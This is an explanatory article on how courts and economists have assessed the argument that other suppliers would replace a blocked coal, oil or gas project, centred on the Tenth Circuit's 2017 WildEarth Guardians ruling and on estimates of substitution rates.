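# How courts have answered the claim that other suppliers would replace a blocked fossil fuel project, and what the answer offers AI regulators

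## What is the claim that someone else will supply the fuel, and how does it reach a court?

Market substitution is the replacement of a blocked project's output by other suppliers. Developers of coal, oil and gas projects cite it when opponents ask a government or a court to stop a project because of its effect on the climate. A developer might argue that if a coal mine does not open, power stations and steelworks will buy the same amount of coal from somebody else, and global emissions will be the same as if the mine had opened. Courts in the United States, Australia and Europe have reached different conclusions about this argument.

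Waratah Coal made this claim in the Land Court of Queensland, Australia, when it sought approval for a new mine. According to the law firm Mallesons, in *Land Court refuses Queensland coal mine on environment and human rights grounds*, the company submitted that approving the mine would make no difference to total emissions because its coal would displace lower-quality coal. The developers of Alpha, another Queensland mine, had earlier argued that coal from other mines would replace theirs, and the state government backed them, according to the news site RenewEconomy. Two Brisbane lawyers, Fulcher and O'Shaughnessy (2023), summarize the argument in *Market Substitution, Climate Change and Coal Royalty Revenue in Queensland and NSW* as "if we don't mine it, someone else will". They add that the Land Court had repeatedly applied it in approving coal mines until shortly before they wrote.

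### Gross and net emissions

The argument depends on whether a decision-maker looks at gross or net emissions. Gross emissions are all the emissions from a project and from the use of its product, with no deduction for what others would have supplied. Net emissions are total emissions with the project minus total emissions without it.

The gross and net figures can differ enormously. The US Bureau of Land Management, which leases out federally owned coal, studied a plan to lease four tracts in Wyoming that would keep two very large mines going. Judge Briscoe (2017) reports both figures in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management*. In gross terms, burning the coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 6% of total US emissions in 2008. In net terms, the bureau found "no appreciable difference" between leasing the coal and leaving it in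 the ground.

The bureau got from 382 million to nothing by assuming perfect substitution, meaning that other suppliers would replace all of the lost output, so that total consumption and emissions stay the same. The share they would really replace, anywhere from 0 to 100%, is the substitution rate. Some simple algebra shows how much hangs on it. Let G be the project's gross emissions, s the substitution rate, and r the emissions of the replacement coal relative to the project's own coal for the same amount of energy. Then

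net emissions = G × (1 − s × r).

With s and r both equal to 1, the net figure is zero. If other suppliers would have replaced only 90% of the Wyoming coal, with coal that burns the same way, the net figure would be about 38 million tons a year, minus whatever gas plants or other generators would have emitted to fill the gap. For a project this big, a small error in the assumption can therefore leave a lot of carbon dioxide out of the estimate.

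Waratah claimed more than perfect substitution, because it said the coal its mine displaced would be dirtier. This makes r greater than 1 in the formula. If replacement coal emits 10% more and replaces everything, refusing the mine *raises* emissions by a tenth of G. But the substitution rate only has to fall below about 91% for refusal to reduce emissions, even with the same dirtier coal.

Carbon leakage, a related idea often raised alongside market substitution, is the movement of production to places with weaker climate rules, which can raise total emissions. Market substitution can also happen within one country, since a nearby mine under the same law could supply the replacement coal. Companies combine the two ideas when they argue that a cut forced on them in a strict country will lead to extra production in a lax one. Walker-Crawford, Reyes and colleagues, in *Corporate defences in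 climate litigation*, a guide published in April 2026, found defendants making this argument about global energy markets.

### Scope 1, 2 and 3

How much the argument matters for a project depends on where the project's emissions arise. Companies and governments usually sort emissions into three "scopes", following an accounting standard called the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. A residents' group relied on the protocol as the globally accepted standard when a coal mine's owner appealed to Australia's High Court against a ruling the group had won (Denman Aberdeen Muswellbrook Scone Healthy Environment Group, *Outline of oral argument*, 2026).

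Scope 1 emissions come from the operation itself. For a coal mine, Environmental Justice Australia's *Climate change in Australia's High Court* gives the example of diesel burned in trucks and excavators. Scope 2 emissions come from generating the electricity the mine buys. Scope 3 emissions are the others along the chain of supply and use, and for a coal mine they come overwhelmingly from customers burning the coal. Planning lawyers often call the emissions from that burning "downstream".

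The planned expansion of Mount Pleasant, the New South Wales mine in that High Court case, would add 870 million tonnes of emissions, 98% of them Scope 3, according to Drugmand (2026), in *Australia’s High Court Invalidates Coal Mine Expansion On Climate Grounds*. The trucks, excavators and electricity make up the other 2%, or around 17 million tonnes. Without the Scope 3 emissions, most of the climate objection to the mine would disappear, which is why developers aim the argument at them. The argument also sounds most plausible there, since a power station that needs coal can burn one mine's product much as it burns another's.

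Another argument about Scope 3 emissions concerns bookkeeping and is easy to confuse with market substitution. In *Submission to the Independent Planning Commission on Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2022), the mine owner's lawyers, Ashurst, told the state's planning commission that almost all of Mount Pleasant's Scope 3 emissions would count under the Paris Agreement as the Scope 1 emissions of the countries importing the coal, such as Japan, India and South Korea. That may well be correct accounting, but it doesn't show whether the emissions would occur without the mine. Ashurst came closer to arguing market substitution when it wrote that Asian power stations would do better to burn coal with a high or fairly high energy content, such as Mount Pleasant's, than low-energy coal.

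The argument also arises over emissions outside Scope 3. Holcim, a Swiss cement maker sued by Indonesian islanders, argued that a ruling against it would only shift emissions to other cement companies. Cement works release most of their carbon dioxide on site. In fossil fuel cases, however, the dispute is nearly always about emissions from customers burning the fuel.

### Three claims in one sentence

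"Someone else will supply it" usually contains three claims, and a person can accept any of them while rejecting the others.

The claim that replacement would be complete is a factual claim about markets. It depends on how much spare coal other mines have, what it costs them to dig and ship it, and what buyers do when the price rises. The Bureau of Land Management pointed to the many other mines that could supply the same power stations. WildEarth Guardians, an environmental group opposing the Wyoming leases, replied that other mines would struggle to supply as much coal at the same price, so cleaner sources would provide a larger share of electricity. Economists can test claims like these, at least roughly.

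Another claim, about proof, is that a decision-maker may assume complete replacement without evidence. Someone could believe that replacement would be nearly complete and still insist that an agency justify that assumption before relying on it. Briscoe notes that WildEarth Guardians gave the bureau no factual support for its objection, and that the bureau had little beyond its own assertions. When neither side has provided numbers, the rule about who must provide them can decide the case.

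The argument also depends on a claim about value, that complete replacement would make the harm acceptable, which coal price data cannot establish. Walker-Crawford and colleagues observe that claimants tend to speak of a duty not to cause foreseeable harm, whatever third parties do, while defendants tend to ask whether stopping one company would reduce total emissions. If the only reason to refuse a mine is to lower global emissions, a refusal that doesn't lower them is hard to defend. But another willing supplier looks much less relevant to whether a public authority should approve a serious harm at all. Judges rarely put the choice between these approaches in openly ethical terms, but it seems to affect how they treat causation and what orders they are willing to make.

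The distinction between these claims matters because "the court rejected market substitution" can mean different things. If a court rules that an agency lacked evidence, it leaves open whether other suppliers would have replaced all of the mine's fuel. Even if a court finds that they would not have, approving the mine might still be justified, since the net emissions could be modest and the benefits large.

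### Judging an agency's study in the United States

The kind of case determines which of the claims a judge can consider. In the United States the argument mostly arises under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study and disclose environmental effects before they decide. For a major project, the agency writes an environmental impact statement. For the Wyoming leases, the bureau published a draft in 2009, took public comments, issued the final version in 2010, and then signed a separate record of decision for each tract.

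In the central part of such a statement, the agency must compare its preferred course with the alternatives, including a no-action alternative in which it does not approve the project. If the agency assumes market substitution, meaning that other mines would supply the same coal, emissions are the same with and without approval. Climate change then makes no difference to the comparison, however large the project's gross emissions are.

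NEPA itself gives nobody a right to sue. Opponents use another statute, the Administrative Procedure Act, under which a court sets aside agency action that is "arbitrary and capricious". As Briscoe lays out the test, an agency fails it by

- ignoring an important aspect of the problem,
- giving an explanation that runs against its own evidence, or one too implausible to put down to expertise,
- not basing its decision on the relevant factors, or
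- making a clear error of judgment.

In NEPA cases judges also ask whether the agency took a "hard look" at the effects of each alternative. This review favours the agency, because the challenger carries the burden of proof and the court will not choose between competing experts. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies even more.

A court applying this test is therefore dealing mainly with the claim about proof. It does not decide whether the harm is acceptable, because NEPA lets an agency choose the more damaging option as long as it discloses rational reasons. A challenger who wins gets a better study. The court can cancel the approval while the agency redoes the work, but it does not have to. In 2017 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the bureau's assumption of perfect substitution was irrational but left the leases in force.

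### Merits review and judicial review in Australia

Australian courts can go further in a merits review, where the court decides afresh whether a project should be approved. The court hears evidence and, as Ashurst put it, "stands in the shoes" of the planning authority. It can consider all of the claims, including the one about value. The New South Wales Land and Environment Court conducted a merits review in the 2019 Rocky Hill case and refused a new coal mine.

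If a mine's opponents win, the mine does not get its consent. The barrister Josie Walker (2019), in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning [2019] NSWLEC 7*, explains that such a decision sets no legal precedent, though other decision-makers may well find its reasoning persuasive. She also points out that these cases can seldom happen. Under the New South Wales rules she describes, both developers and objectors lose the right to a merits appeal if the state's Independent Planning Commission decides after a public hearing. The commission handles any sizeable coal mine that draws more than 25 objections, and it usually holds a hearing. Rocky Hill came to court because the planning authority had refused the mine and the *developer* appealed.

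In Queensland, the Land Court recommends whether to grant a mining lease and a minister decides, as in the 2025 case described in the law firm Ashurst's *Land Court recommends mine expansion not be approved*.

Where merits review is unavailable, opponents can seek judicial review, in which the court decides only whether the official's decision was lawful. This is closer to the American position, and a win can be just as temporary. Walker describes a 2006 case in which the court found an environmental assessment invalid because it left out downstream emissions. The developer supplied the missing assessment, and the mine was approved soon afterwards.

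The latest instance is Mount Pleasant, where a High Court majority found in October 2026 that the planning commission had not properly considered conditions to minimise the project's emissions, including Scope 3. According to Climate Case Chart's *Denman Aberdeen Muswellbrook Scone Healthy Environment Group Inc v MACH Energy Australia*, the High Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the consent could be remedied or was invalid in whole or in part. Less than seven weeks later, MiningMX's *New South Wales passes law to allow major coal mine expansion* (2026) reported that the state had legislated to let the expansion proceed.

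### Private suits against companies

In the remaining route, which involves no permit, claimants sue a company directly and the company raises market substitution in its defence. Walker-Crawford and colleagues studied ten such cases, concentrating on two of the several types of climate suit that companies face. In "polluter pays" cases, the claimants want money for harm that past emissions have caused or threaten to cause. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, asked the German energy company RWE for about $20,000 towards flood protection, a sum based on RWE's share of historical emissions. In "corporate framework" cases, the claimants want a court order governing the company's future conduct. The Belgian farmer Hugues Falys and several campaign groups have asked a court to make TotalEnergies cut its oil and gas by 75% by 2040 and pay damages.

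Companies use the market substitution argument mainly against demands for future cuts. The company says that its rivals would sell whatever it stopped selling, so an order to cut would achieve nothing and the claimants have no real interest in getting one. A Dutch appeal court accepted a version of this in 2024, when it declined to order Shell to reduce its Scope 3 emissions by a set percentage. A claimant who overcame the defence would get an order covering a company's whole business, or a payment from it, which neither an American NEPA case nor an Australian planning case can provide. Few of these suits have reached a final judgment.

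## How much of a blocked project's output would other suppliers replace?

Economists who have estimated the substitution rate for coal and oil mostly put it between about 40% and a little over 75%. At those rates, refusing a project reduces emissions, but by much less than the project's gross emissions. The range is wide because the rate depends on how strongly buyers and sellers react to price, which is hard to measure and changes over time.

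### Deriving the rate

Suppose a government blocks a mine that would have sold q tonnes of coal a year in a market with total sales of Q tonnes. At the old price, buyers want q tonnes more than the remaining mines produce, so the price rises. The higher price leads other mines to dig more coal and some buyers to use less. The price stops rising when the extra production and the reduced use add up to q tonnes.

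Elasticities measure these reactions. The supply elasticity, e, is the percentage by which suppliers raise output when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity, d, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. (Economists write it as a negative number, but the algebra is easier without the minus sign.) If the price rises by a fraction x, and the mine is small compared with the market, other suppliers add e × x × Q tonnes and buyers give up d × x × Q tonnes. Together these have to fill the gap, so

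q = (e + d) × x × Q

and the price rises by x = q / ((e + d) × Q). Putting that back into the two reactions gives

- coal that other suppliers replace = q × e / (e + d)
- coal that nobody burns = q × d / (e + d).

The substitution rate, s in the earlier formula for net emissions, is therefore e / (e + d). Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derive the same result for a world oil market with any number of producing regions. They need to assume only that supply rises and demand falls as the price rises.

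Suppose a blocked mine would have produced 100 units, in a market where the elasticity of supply is 2 and the elasticity of demand is 0.5. Other suppliers replace 2/(2 + 0.5) of the mine's output, or 80 units, and the remaining 20 units are not burned. If the whole market is 10,000 units, blocking the mine raises the price by 0.4%. Other suppliers then produce 0.8% more, which is 80 units, and buyers use 0.2% less, which is 20 units.

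The final formula does not depend on the size of the market, so perfect substitution can't be defended on the grounds that one mine is too small to affect the world price. In a market of a million units, blocking the same mine would raise the price by only 0.004%, which nobody would notice, but the buyers of all million units would face that increase and together would still burn 20 units less. Because responses this small and widely spread can't be observed directly, estimates have to come from models. Prest and colleagues point out that if a well in New Mexico closes and a producer on another continent pumps half a barrel more in response, no one can pick out that half barrel in the data.

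Substitution is perfect only if e / (e + d) equals 1. This requires either that d is zero, meaning buyers purchase the same amount whatever the price, or that other suppliers offer unlimited extra coal at the existing price, so the price never rises. Burke (2020) calls both conditions implausible in *Thermal coal demand and future emissions from the Carmichael Coal Mine*, an expert report on a large Queensland mine. Burke, an economist at the Australian National University, wrote the report at the request of Environmental Justice Australia.

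If d is zero, a carbon tax would not reduce coal use, and few people believe that. Policies aimed at buyers are also partly offset elsewhere. Fuel economy standards, for example, lower the price of oil, so drivers elsewhere burn more of it. Resources for the Future's *Partners, Not Rivals* notes that analysts often overlook this effect, although people routinely raise the same objection to limits on production.

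### Dirtier replacements and other fuels

Dirtier replacement coal can cancel the saving. In the example, refusing the mine avoids the emissions from 100 units of its coal but causes 80 units of other coal to be burned. Total emissions rise only if the replacement coal emits over 25% more per unit than the mine's coal, since 80 × 1.25 = 100. In general, refusal breaks even when the replacement coal emits 1/s times as much per unit, where s is the substitution rate. At a substitution rate of 95%, refusal raises emissions if the replacement coal is 6% dirtier, whereas at 57% the coal would have to be about 75% dirtier.

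Oil fields usually differ too little in emissions per barrel to reach the break-even. Prest and colleagues use data on 586 oil and gas fields, covering emissions from production through to final use. Light oil averages about 500 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per barrel, and oil from the Canadian oil sands, among the dirtiest, averages about 650. The gap is only 30%, largely because about three-quarters of a barrel's emissions come from using the final product, and those emissions vary little between fields. Even if all the replacement for a blocked light-oil field came from oil sands, blocking the field would raise emissions only if more than 77% of its output were replaced.

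An industry analysis carried by Maritime Magazines in 2025 made the common argument that cancelling the Rosebank and Jackdaw fields would make Britain import more oil and so contribute to higher global emissions. European oil is relatively clean in the data above, at about 480 kilograms of emissions a barrel against a world average of 520. But if other producers replace 57% of each lost barrel with average oil, refusing a typical European oil field still avoids roughly 180 kilograms a barrel. Emissions would rise only if other producers replaced more than 92%.

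Fuel switching is a more serious complication. Some of the buyers who give up the 20 units of coal will save energy or install solar panels, but others will burn gas. Suppose gas replaces all the energy in those 20 units and emits half as much. Refusing the project then saves only 10 units' worth of emissions, and the replacement coal would need to be only 12.5% dirtier, rather than 25%, to cancel that saving. The effect is probably smaller for oil. Prest and colleagues put an electric car's emissions per mile at about a quarter to a third of a petrol car's, so a driver who switches still avoids most of the emissions.

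Blocking a gas field can reduce emissions by less than the drop in gas supply would suggest, because some of the buyers who lose gas will burn coal. Suppose other gas suppliers replace 60 of a blocked field's 100 units. If buyers replace half of the remaining 40 with coal, which emits twice as much per unit, the coal emits as much as 40 units of gas. Refusing the project then saves no emissions, even though the substitution rate for gas was only 60%. These numbers are illustrative, and refusal would save much more in a market with cheap renewables.

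### Estimates for oil and gas

*Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets* (Erickson and Lazarus, 2014) used a simple supply and demand model to make an influential early estimate for Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline for crude from the Canadian oil sands. It found that every extra barrel the pipeline brought to market would raise world consumption by 0.6 of a barrel, according to Scientific American's *Keystone XL Would Increase Greenhouse Gas Pollution*. Other suppliers would therefore replace 40% of the oil if the pipeline were blocked, which implies that buyers react to price more strongly than suppliers do. Building the pipeline could add up to 110 million tons of emissions a year, four times the US State Department's upper figure of 27 million.

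After the paper drew a lot of criticism, Lazarus and Erickson (2014) replied with a range of 0 to 110 million tonnes, depending on how much the pipeline increased production. If oil companies would have moved the same crude by rail, for example, the pipeline adds no production, and blocking it leaves no lost output for other suppliers to replace. Whether the pipeline increases production is a separate question from the substitution rate and has to be answered first. Prest and colleagues likewise assume that the oil they remove would have been profitable to produce, since unprofitable oil would have stayed in the ground anyway.

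Their own estimate for oil is more systematic. They collected 21 published estimates of the long-run demand elasticity, ranging from 0.12 to 0.53 with an average of 0.33. Many of these came from studies of petrol. They halved those elasticities because crude oil makes up about half the retail price of petrol, so a 10% rise in the crude price raises the pump price by only about 5%. For supply they found only nine estimates, between 0.25 and 0.55, with an average of 0.42. The averages give a substitution rate of 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.33), or 56%. When they drew pairs of elasticities at random 10,000 times, the mean rate was about 57%.

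They then combined these rates with the emissions data, varying the kind of oil blocked and the source of its replacement. Removing an average barrel saved 220 out of 520 kilograms of emissions, with a 95% range of 30 to 450 kilograms. Emissions fell in nearly 99% of the 1.53 million simulations.

That last figure makes the answer look more certain than it is. The simulations use each study's central estimate without its margin of error, because many of the studies didn't report one. The economists also discarded three demand elasticities as implausible, two very low (0.04 and 0.05) and one very high (1.21). With the average supply elasticity, a demand elasticity of 0.04 would give a substitution rate of 91%, and 1.21 would give 26%. Even without these outliers, pairing the extremes of the remaining estimates gives rates from 32% to 82%. I trust the conclusion that replacement is incomplete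 much more than the 57% figure.

Estimates for gas alone are harder to find. Prest and colleagues exclude gas because of the interaction between gas and coal demand described above. In *Supply-Side Reforms to Oil and Gas Production on Federal Lands*, Prest (2022) models oil and gas together and finds that a ban on leasing US federal land would still cut emissions after replacement, by about a quarter of the reduction the US government originally projected for the Clean Power Plan, an Obama-era rule on power stations.

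### Estimates for coal

The figures for coal tend to be higher. Burke's report on the Carmichael mine concludes that the mine would raise world consumption of thermal coal, which power stations burn, by 23–50% of its output. Other mines would therefore replace 50–77% of that output if the government blocked the mine.

For the low end of that range, 50%, Burke combines a long-run supply elasticity of 1, taken from a model by CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, with a demand elasticity of 1, Burke's own best estimate from research on Chinese coal use and on natural gas. The CSIRO model itself uses a demand elasticity of 0.5, which would put the substitution rate at 67%. The high end comes from simulations of taxes on Australian coal, in which other producers replaced 66–77% of the lost output. Most of the evidence Burke cites therefore points to a rate of two-thirds or more, and the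 50% figure depends on buyers being rather responsive to price. Burke expects demand to become more sensitive to price as alternatives to coal improve.

*Market power rents and climate change mitigation* (Richter, Mendelevitch and Jotzo, 2015) describes an earlier version of those simulations. The model tracks coal from each producing region to its buyers, with separate costs for mining and transport, and producers invest in new capacity whenever that would be profitable, so it doesn't need to assume a supply elasticity. When Australia alone taxes its coal exports at about $7 per tonne of carbon dioxide, increased production in other countries cancels more than 75% of the saving. Most of the increase comes from India and China, which import coal but also have large mines of their own.

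This helps explain why coal and oil differ. Coal is abundant, and some of its largest importers can mine more at home, so supply responds strongly to a higher price. Location also matters, because a mine that supplies a single nearby power station may have few competitors able to deliver there, while an exporter competes with suppliers worldwide. For a globally traded fuel, Prest and colleagues insist on using global elasticities. American shale producers respond to prices more than most producers do, so American supply elasticities would overstate how much of the lost oil suppliers worldwide would replace.

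### Why the true figure might be higher

The best real-world evidence for near-complete replacement comes from China's unofficial ban on Australian coal between 2020 and 2023. Australia had been supplying about 26% of China's imported thermal coal and almost half of its imported metallurgical coal, the kind used in steelmaking. *What lessons can Australia learn from China's coal import bans?* (2026), from the UQ Gas & Energy Transition Research Centre, reports that the trade fell to almost nothing but Chinese coal consumption did not drop. Indonesia, Russia and Mongolia sold China more coal, and China mined more of its own. Some of the Indonesian coal was of lower quality, so emissions very likely rose.

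This shows that a large buyer can find other suppliers fast. It's weaker evidence about the effect of refusing a mine, because the ban closed only one market to Australian coal and Australian companies could still sell to everybody else. Much of what happened may have been coal going to different buyers. The centre also reports that coal prices fell even though Australian exports had not recovered, and it takes this as support for market substitution. But a pandemic and a war in Europe also affected prices in those years, so it is hard to know how prices would have moved otherwise. It is likewise hard to know whether Chinese consumption, which didn't fall, would have grown faster without the ban.

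Developers can also point to the short run. A power station can't change its fuel in a month, so d is close to zero, and if other mines have idle capacity, they will fill almost the whole gap. But without idle capacity, supply can barely respond either. *What the Iran War Teaches Us about the Price Elasticity of Oil Supply* (Kilian and Patel) uses evidence from the 2026 war to show that US oil supply barely responds to price within a month or even a quarter, partly because wells take time to complete. When e and d are both tiny, their ratio could be nearly anything, and losing some supply mainly makes the price jump.

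Prest and colleagues use long-run elasticities because mines and oil fields run for decades. Over that period, buyers can retire a coal plant and suppliers can open new mines, so a longer horizon doesn't automatically favour either argument. An old theory, the Hotelling model, can give a long-run substitution rate of zero because it assumes that owners eventually extract every tonne, so a higher price only makes them extract it sooner. Prest and colleagues reject the model as unrealistic, since cheap clean energy could leave a lot of fuel in the ground for good.

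The current coal market gives some support to each side. Global Energy Monitor (2026) reports that plans for new and larger mines are still growing, although world demand rose by less than 0.5% in 2025. This combination suggests that many companies would want to supply a blocked mine's customers. But less new mining capacity opened in 2025 than in any other year of the past decade. An article in The Conversation argues that most of the world's banks and insurers now refuse new coal projects, so other suppliers will replace less of the lost output in the long run than people expect.

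Oil substitution also depends on OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, some of which keep spare capacity. If OPEC wanted to hold the price at a fixed target, it would pump an extra barrel for each one a government blocked elsewhere, and substitution would be complete for as long as its spare capacity lasted. I think this is the most plausible way the rate could get close to 100%. Prest and colleagues run a case in which all the replacement oil comes from OPEC, but they change only the emissions per barrel, not the substitution rate, so their result doesn't answer this argument.

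Some evidence on cartels, however, suggests that other producers did not fully replace the oil OPEC withheld. *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues, 2024) estimates that OPEC's market power reduced emissions by more than 67 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1970 and 2021, which could not have happened if producers elsewhere had made up the whole shortfall. That rules out unlimited supply from the rest of the world, although it doesn't show what OPEC would do if another producer cut output. A cartel that profits from high prices has a reason to let at least part of the resulting price increase stand.

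### Several refusals at once

All these estimates change if other governments are refusing projects too. The mines that would have expanded to replace the lost coal may then be unable to, which lowers the supply elasticity. If the elasticity falls from 2 to 0.5 in the original example, the substitution rate drops from 80% to 50%, and refusing the same mine saves 50 units instead of 20.

In models, wider restrictions have large effects. Richter and colleagues estimate that a joint export tax by Australia, Colombia, Indonesia and South Africa could cut emissions by up to 200 million tonnes a year, whereas a tax by Australia alone would have little impact. Mendelevitch (2016), in *Testing Supply-Side Climate Policies for the Global Steam Coal Market*, finds that a moratorium on new mines would markedly reduce world coal use by limiting supply and pushing prices up strongly. Under some assumptions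 about reserves, it would keep coal consumption consistent with 1.5–2°C of warming.

A court deciding on one mine can't impose a moratorium, and a developer can fairly point out that its competitors are still getting permits. But the developer can't assume those permits will be granted regardless if the governments issuing them are also relying on the argument that other suppliers would replace whatever they block.

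## Why did a US appeals court call perfect substitution irrational?

The Tenth Circuit's 2017 decision in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* concerned new coal leases for two mines, Black Thunder and North Antelope Rochelle, in Wyoming's Powder River Basin, the largest coal-producing region in the United States. At the rate the bureau assumed, the mines produced 230 million tons a year, or 19.7% of US output. The four tracts that the bureau planned to lease held about 2 billion tons of recoverable coal. According to Briscoe, who wrote the court's opinion, the new coal would keep Black Thunder open for about four more years and North Antelope Rochelle for about nine. Without it, both mines would close once they had used up the coal they already held under lease.

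The bureau had assumed perfect substitution and so dismissed the 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from burning this coal. "Limiting one or even several points of fuel supply will not affect coal use," it told critics. The environmental groups WildEarth Guardians and the Sierra Club sued in 2012. The federal district court in Wyoming upheld the leases without specifically addressing the substitution argument. In September 2017 three appeal judges unanimously reversed that decision. Gilmer (2017) reported the ruling the same day as a win for environmental groups, in *Court spurns BLM's 'irrational' approach to climate review*.

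The mining companies tried to end the case before the judges reached the substitution argument. The groups' members had complained that mining would spoil their enjoyment of the Thunder Basin National Grassland, which overlaps the tracts. The companies argued that only people harmed by climate change could challenge a climate analysis. The judges disagreed, because cancelling the leases would prevent the local harm regardless of which flaw in the study led to the cancellation. The groups therefore did not have to show that emissions from these two mines would hurt any particular person.

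### No evidence for the assumption

The judges gave two reasons for rejecting the bureau's assumption, either of which would have decided the case. One was that the bureau had no evidence for it. In a NEPA case, the court examines the administrative record, which contains the evidence and reasoning behind the agency's decision. Apart from the bureau's own statements, Briscoe found nothing in the record to show that other mines could easily replace 230 million tons of coal a year, or do so at a similar price. The bureau had not discussed how much coal the country had, how fast companies could extract it, or how much more it would cost than Powder River coal.

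Wyoming, which had joined the case on the bureau's side, made a better argument on appeal. It said the replacement coal would come from other mines in the same basin and would be just as cheap. But the bureau had never said this, and its documents referred to mines outside the basin. Briscoe suggests the bureau may have avoided the argument so it wouldn't look captured by the industry. The argument is also partly circular. The bureau controls much of the basin, so it would have been justifying these leases by assuming that it would keep issuing others.

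The bureau relied instead on forecasts that electricity demand would grow and that coal would remain the largest source of power. Even if those forecasts were right, they did not show that refusing the leases would have no effect. Suppose US coal use would grow from 100 units to 120 with the leases, but only to 114 without them. Refusing the leases would then avoid 6 units, even though coal use would still rise. Briscoe called it a "long logical leap" to conclude from rising demand that refusal would have no effect.

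One of the bureau's main sources also contradicted its position. The 2008 *Annual Energy Outlook*, a yearly forecast from the federal Energy Information Administration, included a scenario in which mining coal and moving it by rail cost more than expected. In that scenario, the delivered price of coal in 2030 was 52% higher than in the main forecast, and US coal use was 16% lower. Power companies switched to gas, nuclear and renewables, and plants that turn coal into liquid fuel produced less. The bureau used other parts of the report but left this scenario out.

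In its appeal brief, the bureau admitted that a higher price might reduce demand for coal, but argued that growth in electricity use would outweigh this effect. The judges found no sign that the bureau had weighed the two effects when it made the decision.

### A conclusion contrary to supply and demand

The judges could have stopped there, as the E&E News report *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal* noted, calling the opinion "unusually biting". But Briscoe added that the assumption was irrational because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand, so it would have been arbitrary and capricious even if the bureau had had enough data.

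The bureau had undermined both conditions that could make substitution perfect, namely buyers who don't respond to price and unlimited supply at the existing price. It conceded in court that buyers might respond to price. It had also written in its records of decision that Powder River coal had been displacing other American coal for decades, largely because it was cheaper. If the two mines ran out, it wrote, other producers would probably replace their output with "more costly" coal. Power stations would then have to pay more, and some would burn less coal.

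Judge Baldock, who wrote separately but agreed with the result, set out the reasoning. Refusing the leases would remove about a fifth of the national coal supply. The replacement coal would cost more, so buyers would want less coal, and burning less would reduce the effect on the climate.

In some coal markets, a low-cost mine may be able to close without changing the market price, because enough other mines are ready to produce more at that price. But this depends on what other mines would charge for extra coal, and the bureau had no data on that either.

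Agencies can sometimes rely on extreme assumptions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assume that permanent storage of nuclear waste would never leak. That assumption played a limited part in the commission's analysis, the commission had overstated the environmental effects overall, and the question lay "at the frontiers of science", where courts defer most to agencies. Briscoe found that the coal leases differed on all three points. The substitution assumption came first among the bureau's reasons in all four records of decision, it understated the effect on the climate, and climate science was no longer at the frontier.

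Baldock refused to join that last point. No one had asked the court to settle a question of climate science, Baldock wrote, and judges should probably defer to agencies on such questions. Baldock thought it was simpler to distinguish the coal dispute as one about economics. The judges disagreed about how to treat climate science, but all three thought the economics was too basic for the bureau to defend its assumption by claiming expertise.

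### Earlier rulings

Other American courts had rejected similar arguments. In *Mid States Coalition for Progress v. Surface Transportation Board* (2003), the Eighth Circuit reviewed a plan for a new coal railway. The federal board that approved it said the effect on air quality was too speculative to study. The court replied that only the size of the effect was speculative. The railway would make coal more attractive than competing fuels and so affect long-term demand for it, and the board had to evaluate the consequences.

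The groups challenging the Wyoming leases cited *Mid States*, but the Tenth Circuit distinguished it. Briscoe wrote that the railway board had ignored the effects of extra coal use altogether, whereas the bureau had analysed them irrationally. The agencies made different errors, but the economics is the same in both cases, since a new railway makes coal cheaper for power stations and refusing a lease makes it more expensive.

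The other early ruling came from Colorado, where environmental groups challenged an expansion of the West Elk coal mine and an exception to a forest protection rule. The exception allowed road building for coal mining on about 20,000 acres. According to a later order in *High Country Conservation Advocates v. United States Forest Service*, Judge Jackson found in 2014 that the impact statement for the expanded lease discussed the expected benefits of more mining but left out environmental harms. He also rejected the argument that the same amount of coal would burn with or without the forest exception, because a larger supply of cheap coal would at some point affect demand. Briscoe cites *High Country* only in a footnote about who may sue, so the Tenth Circuit did not rely on it for its view of the economics.

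Burger and Wentz (2017) surveyed the case law shortly before the Tenth Circuit ruled and found that courts had generally required agencies to evaluate emissions from the supply and use of fossil fuels as indirect effects of a project. *Best Practices for Substitution Analysis* (2023), a policy brief, states that many courts have rejected perfect substitution and advises agencies not to treat demand as fixed. The Australian judge in the Rocky Hill case also cited the Tenth Circuit's decision.

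### How much carbon dioxide would refusal have avoided?

The forecast the Tenth Circuit cited allows a rough estimate of the emissions that refusal would have avoided, which the court did not calculate. For price changes as large as 52%, economists usually use logarithms to calculate elasticity. Coal use was 0.84 times, and the price 1.52 times, the level in the main forecast, and ln(0.84) / ln(1.52) is about −0.4. Ignoring the minus sign, the demand elasticity, d, is about 0.4.

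Each year, refusal would avoid carbon dioxide from coal equal to the 382 million tons times d / (e + d), the share of the lost coal that other suppliers would not replace. The forecast gives no value for the supply elasticity, e, so the three values in this table are only illustrative.

| Supply elasticity (illustrative) | Share of the coal replaced | CO2 from coal avoided a year | Same, allowing for the mines' size |
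|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 109 million tons | 118 million tons |
| 2 | 83% | 64 million tons | 70 million tons |
| 4 | 91% | 35 million tons | 38 million tons |

The formula is only approximate here because it assumes the blocked mines are a small part of the market. The last column avoids that assumption by solving for the new coal price directly, with the same elasticities. The savings are slightly larger, mainly because only the remaining four-fifths of the industry can expand. In this version, the coal price rises by about 17%, 10% and 5% respectively.

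Even the smallest saving in the table, 35 million tons a year, is about half a percent of total US emissions in 2008. WildEarth Guardians estimates that mining and burning all the coal in the four tracts would release more than 3.3 billion metric tons. If other mines replaced between 71% and 91% of the coal, refusing the leases would avoid roughly 300 to 940 million tons over their life, before subtracting emissions from other energy sources used in place of the coal.

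If gas plants supplied all the missing electricity and emitted half as much as coal plants, their emissions would cut the annual savings from 109, 64 and 35 million tons to about 55, 32 and 17 million. The replacement coal might also be dirtier, but refusal would still reduce emissions from coal unless the replacement emitted at least 40%, 20% or 10% more for the same energy, depending on the supply elasticity.

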